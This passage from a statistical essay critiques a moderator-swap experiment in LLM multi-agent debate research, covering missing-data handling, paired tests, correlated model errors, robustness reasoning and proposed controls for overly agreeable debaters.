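upper limit = −2 + √(6.4² + 13.1²) ≈ +13

*Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* describes the study behind this method. Newcombe compared eleven ways of calculating such an interval, mainly for groups of 5 to 50. Newcombe's own method captured the true difference more reliably than the simple ones.

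The data are therefore compatible with Claude Sonnet lowering the rate of full consensus by as much as 15 points or raising it by as much as 13. The 90% interval used in equivalence tests runs from −13 to +10 points, so the swap would fail such a test with a ten-point margin.

In these five scenarios, the high consensus rate clearly didn't require gpt-4o-mini as moderator. Even the lower end of Claude Sonnet's Wilson interval, 76%, is far above the 6% and 9% consensus rates of the designs that ended without a vote on a proposal.

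### Ten debates without a synthesis

The two arms have different denominators because gpt-4o-mini produced a synthesis for only 40 of the 50 sets of statements. Claude Sonnet produced one for all 50. Cooper and Velásquez left the ten missing debates out of gpt-4o-mini's rate. By scenario, the counts are:

| Scenario | gpt-4o-mini: no synthesis | gpt-4o-mini: full consensus | Claude Sonnet: full consensus |
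|---|---|---|---|
| hospital_allocation | 6 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 |
| pharma_whistleblower | 0 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| aging_parent | 2 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| av_engineer | 0 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| research_volunteer | 2 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 10 | 36 of 40 | 44 of 50 |

Cooper and Velásquez explain the unequal denominators in a note and say that Fisher's test remains valid. The test works with groups of different sizes, but it can't correct for how debates were dropped from the smaller group. If the moderator's behaviour determines which debates are counted, dropping the rest can hide the effect the swap is supposed to measure.

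Suppose a team has 50 sets of statements like those in the library debate, 30 of them easy to reconcile and 20 hard. Moderator A writes a synthesis only for the easy ones, and 27 of those 30 debates reach full consensus. Moderator B writes one for all 50, and 27 of the easy debates and 18 of the hard ones reach full consensus. Both moderators have a published consensus rate of 90%, but B produced consensus in 45 debates and A in 27.

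Social scientists call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, which means selecting or adjusting data by something the treatment may have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that removing observations this way distorts estimates even in a randomised experiment. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, recommends giving the number of participants at each stage, because those excluded after allocation probably don't represent the whole group.

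Six of the ten debates missing from the swap came from hospital_allocation, where Claude Sonnet reached full consensus in every debate. Counting the missing debates as failures, the replacement moderator reached full consensus in 4 of 10 debates in that scenario, against 10 of 10 for Claude Sonnet (Fisher p = 0.01). The p-value exaggerates the evidence, because this is the most extreme of five scenarios and was picked out after seeing the results. Still, Claude Sonnet's results show that another moderator could reconcile the statements in these six debates.

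How to treat the ten debates depends on why they have no synthesis, which the paper doesn't explain. In the protocol, the moderator writes the synthesis after the debaters finish Round 2, but according to a note to the results, the ten debates produced no synthesis "in Round 2". Perhaps gpt-4o-mini judged the positions irreconcilable, or wrote something that the program couldn't read. The rules may also have differed between the arms. If, for instance, the program allowed gpt-4o-mini to decline but required a synthesis from Claude Sonnet, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the moderator model.

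Some of the ten may have been successes. In a later set of debates, 22 of 60 skipped the final vote because the debaters already agreed, and Cooper and Velásquez counted those as converged. The paper contains no evidence either way on whether this happened in the swap.

*Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* lists the usual ways medical trials handle missing outcomes, including leaving the patients out, counting them all as failures and counting them all as successes. A comparison of the two moderators can also use only the 40 debates that both completed. Claude Sonnet's count for those isn't in the paper, but it follows from the table. All ten lost debates were in three scenarios where Claude Sonnet reached consensus in all 30 debates, so removing them takes away ten of its successes and leaves 34 of 40.

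| Treatment of the ten debates | gpt-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet | Difference (95% Newcombe interval) | Fisher p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of one arm, as published | 36 of 40 | 44 of 50 | −2 points (−15 to +13) | 1.0 |
| Left out of both arms | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 | −5 points (−20 to +10) | 0.74 |
| Counted as failures | 36 of 50 | 44 of 50 | +16 points (0 to +31) | 0.08 |
| Counted as successes | 46 of 50 | 44 of 50 | −4 points (−17 to +9) | 0.74 |

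The intervals and p-values treat all the debates as independent, although both moderators used the same statements and the debates cluster in five scenarios. These statistics are useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on ten debates. Claude Sonnet is slightly behind in three rows and well ahead in the fourth.

The two denominators measure different things. Counting the ten missing syntheses as failures measures how often the whole procedure turns a set of statements into full consensus. That is the best measure of moderator dependence if gpt-4o-mini caused them, because failing to write a proposal is then one way a moderator changes the outcome. Someone deciding which moderator to deploy would also want this figure.

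Comparing the moderators on the 40 debates where both wrote a proposal shows whether debaters accept one moderator's proposals more readily than the other's on the same statements. This comparison covers only debates for which gpt-4o-mini could write a proposal, so it may not apply to harder ones.

The published figures, 36 of 40 and 44 of 50, each fairly describe the outcomes of debates in which that moderator wrote a synthesis. They are harder to defend as a comparison between moderators, because Claude Sonnet's 50 debates include the ten that gpt-4o-mini didn't complete.

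The choice of whom to count can matter even more than it does here. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared 100 human groups discussing a logic puzzle with LLM agents that started from the same people's answers. About a fifth of the people never posted a message. The human groups' full-consensus rate was 24% when Shao counted every member's last recorded answer and 57% when he counted only members who had posted. In one of the two modes tested, the agents' rate was 62 percentage points higher than the humans' across all groups, but 34 points higher in the 45 groups where everyone had posted.

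Shao preregistered the all-groups comparison but adopted the narrower one after seeing the data, and disclosed this in the paper. Researchers who swap moderators can avoid this problem by deciding before the first run how to count a debate without a synthesis.

### Scenarios at the ceiling

We can learn little from three of the five scenarios about whether one moderator's proposals win more votes than the other's. In hospital_allocation, aging_parent and research_volunteer, every debate that got a synthesis reached full consensus, 20 of 20 under gpt-4o-mini and 30 of 30 under Claude Sonnet. This is a ceiling effect, where results are too close to the maximum to show an improvement. One moderator might write much better proposals, but the votes wouldn't show it because the debaters accepted every proposal from both.

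That leaves 20 debates per moderator in the two scenarios where some proposals failed. Of these, gpt-4o-mini reached consensus in 16 and Claude Sonnet in 14, a difference of −10 percentage points with an interval from −35 to +17. The overall interval is about half as wide, largely because it includes the scenarios where every debate reached consensus. Those scenarios are good evidence that both moderators succeed on easy material, but a reader might mistake the extra precision for evidence about difficult debates.

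The ceiling also affects the published gap of two points. The three easy scenarios account for 30 of Claude Sonnet's 50 debates but only 20 of gpt-4o-mini's 40, because all the missing debates are from these scenarios. The easy scenarios therefore raise Claude Sonnet's rate more. If each scenario has equal weight, the rates are 92% for gpt-4o-mini and 88% for Claude Sonnet, a gap of four points.

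In the two remaining scenarios, full consensus rose from 7 to 8 of 10 in pharma_whistleblower and fell from 9 to 6 of 10 in av_engineer. Averaging the two changes hides part of the drop in av_engineer.

The drop in av_engineer is 30 points, but with ten debates per moderator the p-value is about 0.30 and the interval runs from −60 to +8 points. Claude Sonnet would have had to fall to 3 of 10 for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. Arawjo's software for analysing AI evaluations reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The data are too few to establish that Claude Sonnet does worse in this scenario, but they also give no reason to dismiss a drop of this size.

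Cooper and Velásquez say the drop is consistent with a structurally harder conflict in av_engineer. That explanation fits the counts poorly, because with gpt-4o-mini as moderator, nine of the ten av_engineer debates reached consensus, and fewer did in pharma_whistleblower. Something about Claude Sonnet's proposals may have made the conflict harder to settle, or the drop may be due to chance. A good start would be to read both moderators' proposals for the same ten debates, and then run more av_engineer debates.

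### Comparing the same debates

Fisher's test treats the two arms as unrelated groups, although each Claude Sonnet debate used the same statements as a debate planned for gpt-4o-mini. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It uses only the pairs in which one moderator succeeded and the other failed, called discordant pairs. If the moderators are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one.

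*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates the test with 21 children who had their airways examined before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed over-reactive airways, one recovered, and the other 13 didn't change. If the transplant had no effect, each of the eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as lopsided as seven to one, in either direction, would then be 0.070.

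The exact version of this test tends to give p-values that are too large in small samples. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed result, here 8/256, or about 0.031, which lowers the p-value to 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues checked both versions in 9,595 settings with no true difference. The mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded 5%, and the exact test's rate was below 3% in 88% of the settings. Arawjo also recommends the mid-p version for paired yes-or-no outcomes in small evaluations.

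For the swap, the published totals aren't enough to run the test. On the 40 shared debates, gpt-4o-mini failed in four and Claude Sonnet in six, but the paper doesn't say how many of these were the same debates. From the counts by scenario, the overlap is at most three: two in pharma_whistleblower and one in av_engineer. Each possible overlap gives a different p-value:

| Debates where both failed | Only gpt-4o-mini failed | Only Claude Sonnet failed | Mid-p, 40 shared debates | Mid-p, ten missing debates counted as failures |
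|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The last column adds the ten missing debates, counting each as a failure for gpt-4o-mini only. The exact test gives p-values of 0.63 to 0.75 for the shared debates and 0.06 to 0.12 when the missing debates are included.

The overlap hardly matters for the shared debates, since none of the p-values is close to significant. If the missing debates count as failures, whether the mid-p value is below 0.05 depends on the overlap. That threshold is a poor basis for a conclusion, especially with debates clustered in five scenarios, but readers should be able to do the calculation.

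The same gap prevents an exact interval for the paired difference. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price method, which calculates the interval after adding one to each count of discordant pairs. For the 40 shared debates, the interval is −21 to +11 points if no debate failed under both moderators and −16 to +7 if three did. *evalci* instead reports a bootstrap interval with each paired test, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the observed differences. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals for paired yes-or-no data were too narrow even with 100 items, so they are a poor choice for a comparison of 40 debates.

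The remedy is to publish one row per debate, with the scenario, the sample number, each moderator's outcome and a note of any missing synthesis. Cooper and Velásquez say their code and raw outputs are in a public repository, so others may be able to reconstruct these rows. Their report is already more informative than most, because its counts by scenario are detailed enough to reveal the problem with the denominators. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

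### Debates outside the swap

Cooper and Velásquez swapped the moderator in only half of the planned debates behind the 95% headline figure. They did not run the other 50, which had gpt-4o debaters, with Claude Sonnet as moderator. Under gpt-4o-mini, eight of those 50 debates got no synthesis and the other 42 all reached full consensus. Running them with Claude Sonnet could have shown whether it produces the missing syntheses in this half too, or whether gpt-4o debaters ever reject its proposals.

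The swap also left out the paper's replication on 30 everyday dilemmas, which would have been a better basis for it than five scenarios. In that replication, gpt-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each supplied the debaters for one debate per dilemma, and gpt-4o-mini moderated all 60 debates. Of these, 22 reached agreement before the final vote, and 35 of the other 38 reached full consensus in it. Cooper and Velásquez describe this as 100% "combined convergence", but that figure must include the three debates that fell short of full consensus.

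Claude Sonnet also moderated 60 other debates in the paper, and only 52% of them reached full consensus. Comparing this figure with the replication can't isolate the moderator's effect, because the 60 debates used a different sample of 30 dilemmas and another pair of debater models, and gpt-4o-mini moderated none of them. The denominator seems to differ too. The paper counts 126 final votes for these debates, enough for 42 debates with three voters, yet calculates the 52% from all 60. Debates that never reached the vote apparently count as failures here, while the published swap excludes them. Still, the 52% suggests that Claude Sonnet's 88% may be specific to the five scenarios in the swap.

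### Wording the result

"Not moderator-specific" claims more than these data can support, whatever the votes reveal about real agreement. An accurate report would give both denominators, the interval and the limits of the material, for example:

In debates between gpt-5.4-nano debaters on five scenarios, full consensus remained common when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced gpt-4o-mini as moderator. Debaters reached it in 44 of 50 debates (88%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 36 of the 40 debates (90%) in which gpt-4o-mini produced a synthesis, a difference of −2 percentage points (95% interval −15 to +13). The 40 exclude ten further debates in which gpt-4o-mini produced no synthesis. These results do not rule out a substantial moderator effect in either direction.

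## What a moderator swap can and cannot show

With more debates, Cooper and Velásquez might have shown that their two moderators are equivalent within a chosen margin, or that they differ. Neither finding would settle whether the result holds for other moderators and debaters, or whether the debaters reached good compromises.

### Equivalent, different or inconclusive

Suppose a team swaps moderators in debates like the library one, with a ten-point equivalence margin. If the 90% interval for the difference in full-consensus rates lies inside the margin, the team can claim that replacing moderator A with moderator B changes the rate by less than ten points in debates of this kind. The claim covers only how often the debaters reach full consensus, not what they agree to. A's proposals might drop the fines and block further borrowing while B's keep the fines for popular novels, and the debaters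 might accept each kind 90% of the time. Parisi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in human groups, where facilitators changed how the groups divided money between charities without significantly improving agreement.

The team should therefore compare the proposals next. A scorer from an unrelated model family can record the main decision in each one, and the team can count how often A and B reached the same decision on the same statements. That count also needs a baseline, which is how often two runs of A match. If A and B match in 70% of debates, the swap changed little if two runs of A match in 72%, but it changed many of the compromises if they match in 95%. The team should also check whether the same debates failed under both moderators.

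Now suppose that A reaches 90%, B reaches 75%, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. The rate depends on the moderator, but the swap doesn't show which moderator is right. A's rate may be higher because its proposals are fairer, or because they are too vague for anyone to object to. The team should publish both figures and read the proposals from debates where the outcomes differ. Testing a third moderator can show whether A or B is the unusual one. The study's main conclusion may still hold. If an older debate format reaches 60% under both moderators, the new format does better with either one, but the size of the gain depends on the moderator.

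A swap is inconclusive when the interval includes zero and also extends beyond the margin, as in the swap by Cooper and Velásquez with a ten-point margin. The interval is still worth reporting because it can be evidence against very large effects. The remedy is more debates, preferably on new scenarios. Adding debates and retesting until the swap passes is a mistake, because each extra test makes a chance pass more likely. It is safer to treat the inconclusive swap as a pilot and use it to plan a new one of fixed size.

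### From a few moderators to others

Even a clear pass covers only the moderators tested. Suppose that a share *q* of all possible replacements would give a different result from the original. If a team draws *k* replacements at random, the probability that all of them agree with the original is (1 − *q*)^*k*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *q* gives the 95% upper bound on the share that would disagree:

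upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*)

| Replacements tested, all agreeing | Upper bound on the share that would disagree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These figures are upper limits on the share of moderators that would disagree, not estimates of it. After a single agreement, that share could still be as high as 95%, but the result isn't evidence that it is. The formula also assumes that every comparison gives the correct answer, so an inconclusive swap doesn't count as an agreement.

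In practice, researchers choose moderators that they know, can afford and can already access, rather than drawing them at random, and these models may behave more alike than the rest. A team can get around this by making a narrower claim. For example, it could list ten models that its readers are likely to use, then pick five at random and test them. If all five agree with the original, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most three of the ten would disagree. This 30% bound is tighter than the formula's 45% for five replacements because the team has tested half of the list.

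Testing current models as moderators cannot show how later ones will behave. A new version may write longer proposals or return a refusal instead, and a vendor can change a model without changing its name. A report of a swap should therefore give the exact model versions and the dates of the runs.

### Models from different companies share mistakes

Agreement between two moderators is weaker evidence if both have the same bias. Researchers have measured shared bias mainly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. These averages include pairs from the same company, but models from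 different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet when both were wrong they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time.

Two accurate models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

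CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. For two models that are right on 80% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.65. If they agree 79% of the time, their CAPA, which is 0 when models agree no more than chance predicts, is about 0.4. Among 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that CAPA between models from different developers rose with accuracy. A team that tests only the strongest model from each vendor may therefore choose moderators that make many of the same mistakes.

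Judge models also gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. Nine judges marked free-text answers without seeing the correct ones, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of this arose because accurate models both deserve higher marks and resemble capable judges, but with accuracy held constant the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama answered more of the multiple-choice versions correctly (51% against 41%). The study could not establish that similarity caused the higher marks.

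With three or more moderators, comparing them in pairs doesn't show how often they all fail together. If each of three moderators writes a vague proposal in half of all debates, and any two are both vague in a quarter, all three could be vague together in a quarter of the debates or in none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures how much it matters. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems the estimate is rough, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

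Chen also measured how errors correlate between models, using 15 models and a mixed set of questions. The average correlation was 0.528 for models from the same vendor and 0.459 for models from different vendors. If moderators follow the same pattern, swapping in one from another vendor removes only a small part of the overlap. But none of these studies measured how models write compromises, so the overlap between moderators could be larger or smaller.

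### When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Robustness analysis is the practice of checking whether several methods give the same result, and philosophers of science have long debated what a result gains from such agreement. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach traces much of the debate to the biologist Richard Levins, who was concerned in 1966 that every model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting what they had in common.

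The philosopher William Wimsatt pointed out that if *n* methods each go wrong independently with probability *p*, they all go wrong with probability *p*^*n*. Suppose that a moderator produces a misleading consensus in 20% of debates. Three independent moderators would all mislead in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of debates. Now suppose that half of the 20% comes from a fault that every moderator shares, such as wording proposals too vaguely for anyone to object. All three will then mislead in at least 10% of debates, and adding more moderators with the same fault can't bring the figure below that.

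Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that the models in Levins's procedure cannot be independent, because the procedure requires them to share a biological assumption. If that assumption produces the result, finding the result in one model makes it likely in the next. They also criticised the method for offering confirmation without new observations. *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, a reply to them, calls robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

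A moderator swap produces new observations, since the debaters cast new votes. The objection about independence still applies, because both moderators work from the same statements and face the same voters. Biologists had a similar problem with the mesosome, a supposed structure inside bacteria. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes how researchers in the 1950s and 1960s saw it with electron and light microscopes, after several methods of preparing the cells, and in many species. Most scientists later concluded that the preparation had created it, partly because newer methods of fixing the bacteria gave different results. Changing the moderator can't reveal a consensus that the debaters' prompt creates, just as changing the microscope could not have revealed that the preparation created the mesosome.

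Schupbach replies that experiments need not be fully independent, because scientists often learn from ones that are alike in almost every respect. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other plants in case the pollen's unusual shape was the cause, and powdered minerals in case the cause was a vital force in living matter. Each new experiment changed little, but it ruled out an explanation that the previous ones had left open. On this view, a new method adds support when the favoured explanation predicts that the result will appear again and a rival predicts that it won't.

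This account fits Cooper and Velásquez's moderator swap well. If their high consensus rate had arisen because gpt-4o-mini was unusually good at winning votes, consensus should have fallen sharply under Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it didn't. Another rival explanation is that the debaters accept nearly any reasonable-sounding proposal. The swap gives no reason to reject this one, because it predicts high consensus under both moderators. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes the corresponding point about scientific models, that showing a result doesn't need one assumption does not make the other assumptions irrelevant.

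Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it often fails for agreement between models. If several models of an epidemic all predict that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the fact that it would work in the real world can't by itself explain why they agree. We must also assume that the models are adequate for the question, and they can't all be adequate in the required way if they make incompatible assumptions about the same epidemic.

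This objection affects a moderator swap only when the results are used to make claims about people. The votes are direct evidence for a claim about the debates themselves, such as "These debaters usually accept a proposal from either moderator." But "Parents and readers in the town would accept this library policy" treats the debaters as a model of people. Getting the same result with both moderators can't support that claim without separate evidence that LLM debaters vote as those people would.

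### Debaters that agree too easily

A moderator swap keeps the debaters, their prompts, the rules, the questions and the measure of consensus the same. This isolates the moderator's effect, but it also leaves any faults in those parts unchanged. For example, if three debaters each vote yes 97% of the time regardless of the proposal, and their votes are independent, they will reach full consensus in about 91% of debates (0.97³) under every moderator.

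*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured how readily debaters agree. Groups of two or three models answered 50 survey questions on political and social issues, then replied to one another and labelled each reply with how far they agreed with the message it answered. With no instruction about tone, debaters labelled between 64.7% and 92.4% of replies "strongly agree", depending on the group. When they were told to test each position and agree only for a substantive reason, this fell to between 9.5% and 19.3%. A line in the debaters' prompt can therefore have a very large effect on stated agreement, and swapping the moderator leaves that line unchanged.

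The debaters' answers changed much less than their labels. In 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a debater's last answer was the same as its first. Debaters that start with the same answer have no reason to change it, so Qian added a harder test, in which one debater was privately told to oppose the other's central conclusion. Strong agreement fell from 50.0% to 6.3% of the other debater's replies, but that debater changed its answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

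Stated agreement was still informative in some exchanges. When a debater strongly agreed with a message that had challenged it, the debater changed its answer in every case in two kinds of group and in 55% of cases in the third, though each figure comes from 20 cases or fewer. The software can also have a "chairman" model write a synthesis, but the analysis doesn't use this feature, so the results don't show how debaters would vote on a moderator's proposal.

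Agreement can also rise while accuracy falls. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, gave ten copies of a small model questions with known answers, over three rounds. In the debates, each copy read the other nine copies' reasoning before revising its answer. In a control condition, the copies revised alone. Consensus here means the average share of copies that gave the most common answer, and accuracy is the share of questions on which the vote chose the correct one:

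| Model and test | Consensus: debate | Consensus: alone | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 83.5% | 73.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama, mathematics | 67.6% | 46.5% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral, mathematics | 42.3% | 55.2% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, exam questions | 90.1% | 81.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama, exam questions | 79.6% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
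| Ministral, exam questions | 83.5% | 84.1% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Debate raised consensus for Qwen and Llama but not for Ministral. It was never more accurate than revising alone, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. On the exam questions, at least one Qwen copy had the correct answer 74.3% of the time, but the correct answer won the vote only 60.7% of the time.

The uncertainty is probably larger than the paper reports. Its margin of 5.5 points for Qwen's debates on the exam questions is what 300 independent questions would give, but the test used 100 questions three times each. The debates also used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and no moderator. The results show that more consensus does not always mean better answers, but they do not show how often this happens with stronger models or with proposals written by a moderator.

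### Controls for the remaining doubts

Each of these doubts calls for a different control. "Suggestion" marks controls that extend published ones to votes on a moderator's proposal:

| Doubt | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters accept anything | Have them vote on an irrelevant proposal | Suggestion; Bertalanič and Fortuna used unrelated reasoning and Qian used neutral filler in place of debaters' messages |
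| Debaters don't defend their positions | Have them vote on a one-sided proposal | Suggestion |
| The discussion contributes nothing | Hold the vote without a discussion | Suggestion; Bertalanič and Fortuna had debaters revise alone |
| The scorer shares a bias with the moderator | Use an independent scorer | Qian used a judge from a separate model family |
| The result is peculiar to these debaters | Use other debaters | Both studies compared several models |
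| The debaters agree on wrong answers | Use questions with known answers | Bertalanič and Fortuna did this |

In the library debate, an irrelevant proposal might extend the opening hours. If the debaters accept it as a settlement of the dispute over fines, their votes mean little. Rejecting it shows only that they noticed the change of subject, so the one-sided proposal is a better test. It might keep every fine and double those on popular novels, which suits the reader but not the librarian or the parent. The original moderator can be instructed to write a proposal that favours one debater, so that its style and length match the real syntheses.

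Suppose that the debaters reach full consensus on 90% of moderator A's syntheses and 88% of moderator B's. If they also reach it on 85% of the one-sided proposals, high consensus was almost certain with either moderator, and the small difference between A and B is weak evidence about either. If they accept only 5% of the one-sided proposals, their votes depend on what a proposal contains, and the similar results for A and B are much stronger evidence. In the swap by Cooper and Velásquez, debaters did reject some proposals, but we can't tell from the counts whether they did so because of the content. A team that can add only one extra control will probably learn most from one-sided proposals.

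In a vote without discussion, the moderator writes its synthesis from the opening statements alone, and the debaters vote without having read one another's arguments. Saved opening statements can be reused, so only the synthesis and the votes have to be generated. If full consensus is as common as it was with discussion, the discussion wasn't necessary for the reported rate, although it may still have changed what the debaters agreed on.

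An independent scorer should not be told which moderator wrote a proposal. Qian similarly hid the debaters' own labels and the tone instructions from the judge. In a check of 50 replies, a second judge model matched the first judge's rating on 44, and one of the paper's authors matched it on 43. Models from different vendors can be similar enough that a sample is worth checking by hand even when the scorer has no connection to either moderator.

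Trying other debaters matters because debate can have opposite effects on different models, as Ministral's results show. Checking results against known answers is harder in a study of compromises, since the library question has no known answer. The team could run the same procedure on factual questions where the debaters initially disagree, then count how often they reach full consensus on a wrong answer. This would test whether the procedure rewards agreement over accuracy, but good results wouldn't show that the library compromise is fair.

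### Why a small swap is still worth running

Swapping the moderator on saved statements requires few model calls and no new scenarios or human raters. In the design used by Cooper and Velásquez, each debate needs two proposals and six votes from the first synthesis onward, so re-running 50 debates takes about 400 calls.

A small swap can miss a ten-point effect, but it is good for detecting results that depend on one model. With 50 independent debates per moderator, it would almost certainly detect a fall in full consensus from 90% to 50%. Modest checks have already exposed weaknesses in published findings, for example when Elasky and colleagues gave their saved transcripts to a larger judge. In their survey of the philosophical debate, Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that finding a result fragile can be at least as valuable as finding it robust.

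A successful small swap is useful too, because it weakens the suspicion that a result depends on something peculiar to the original moderator.
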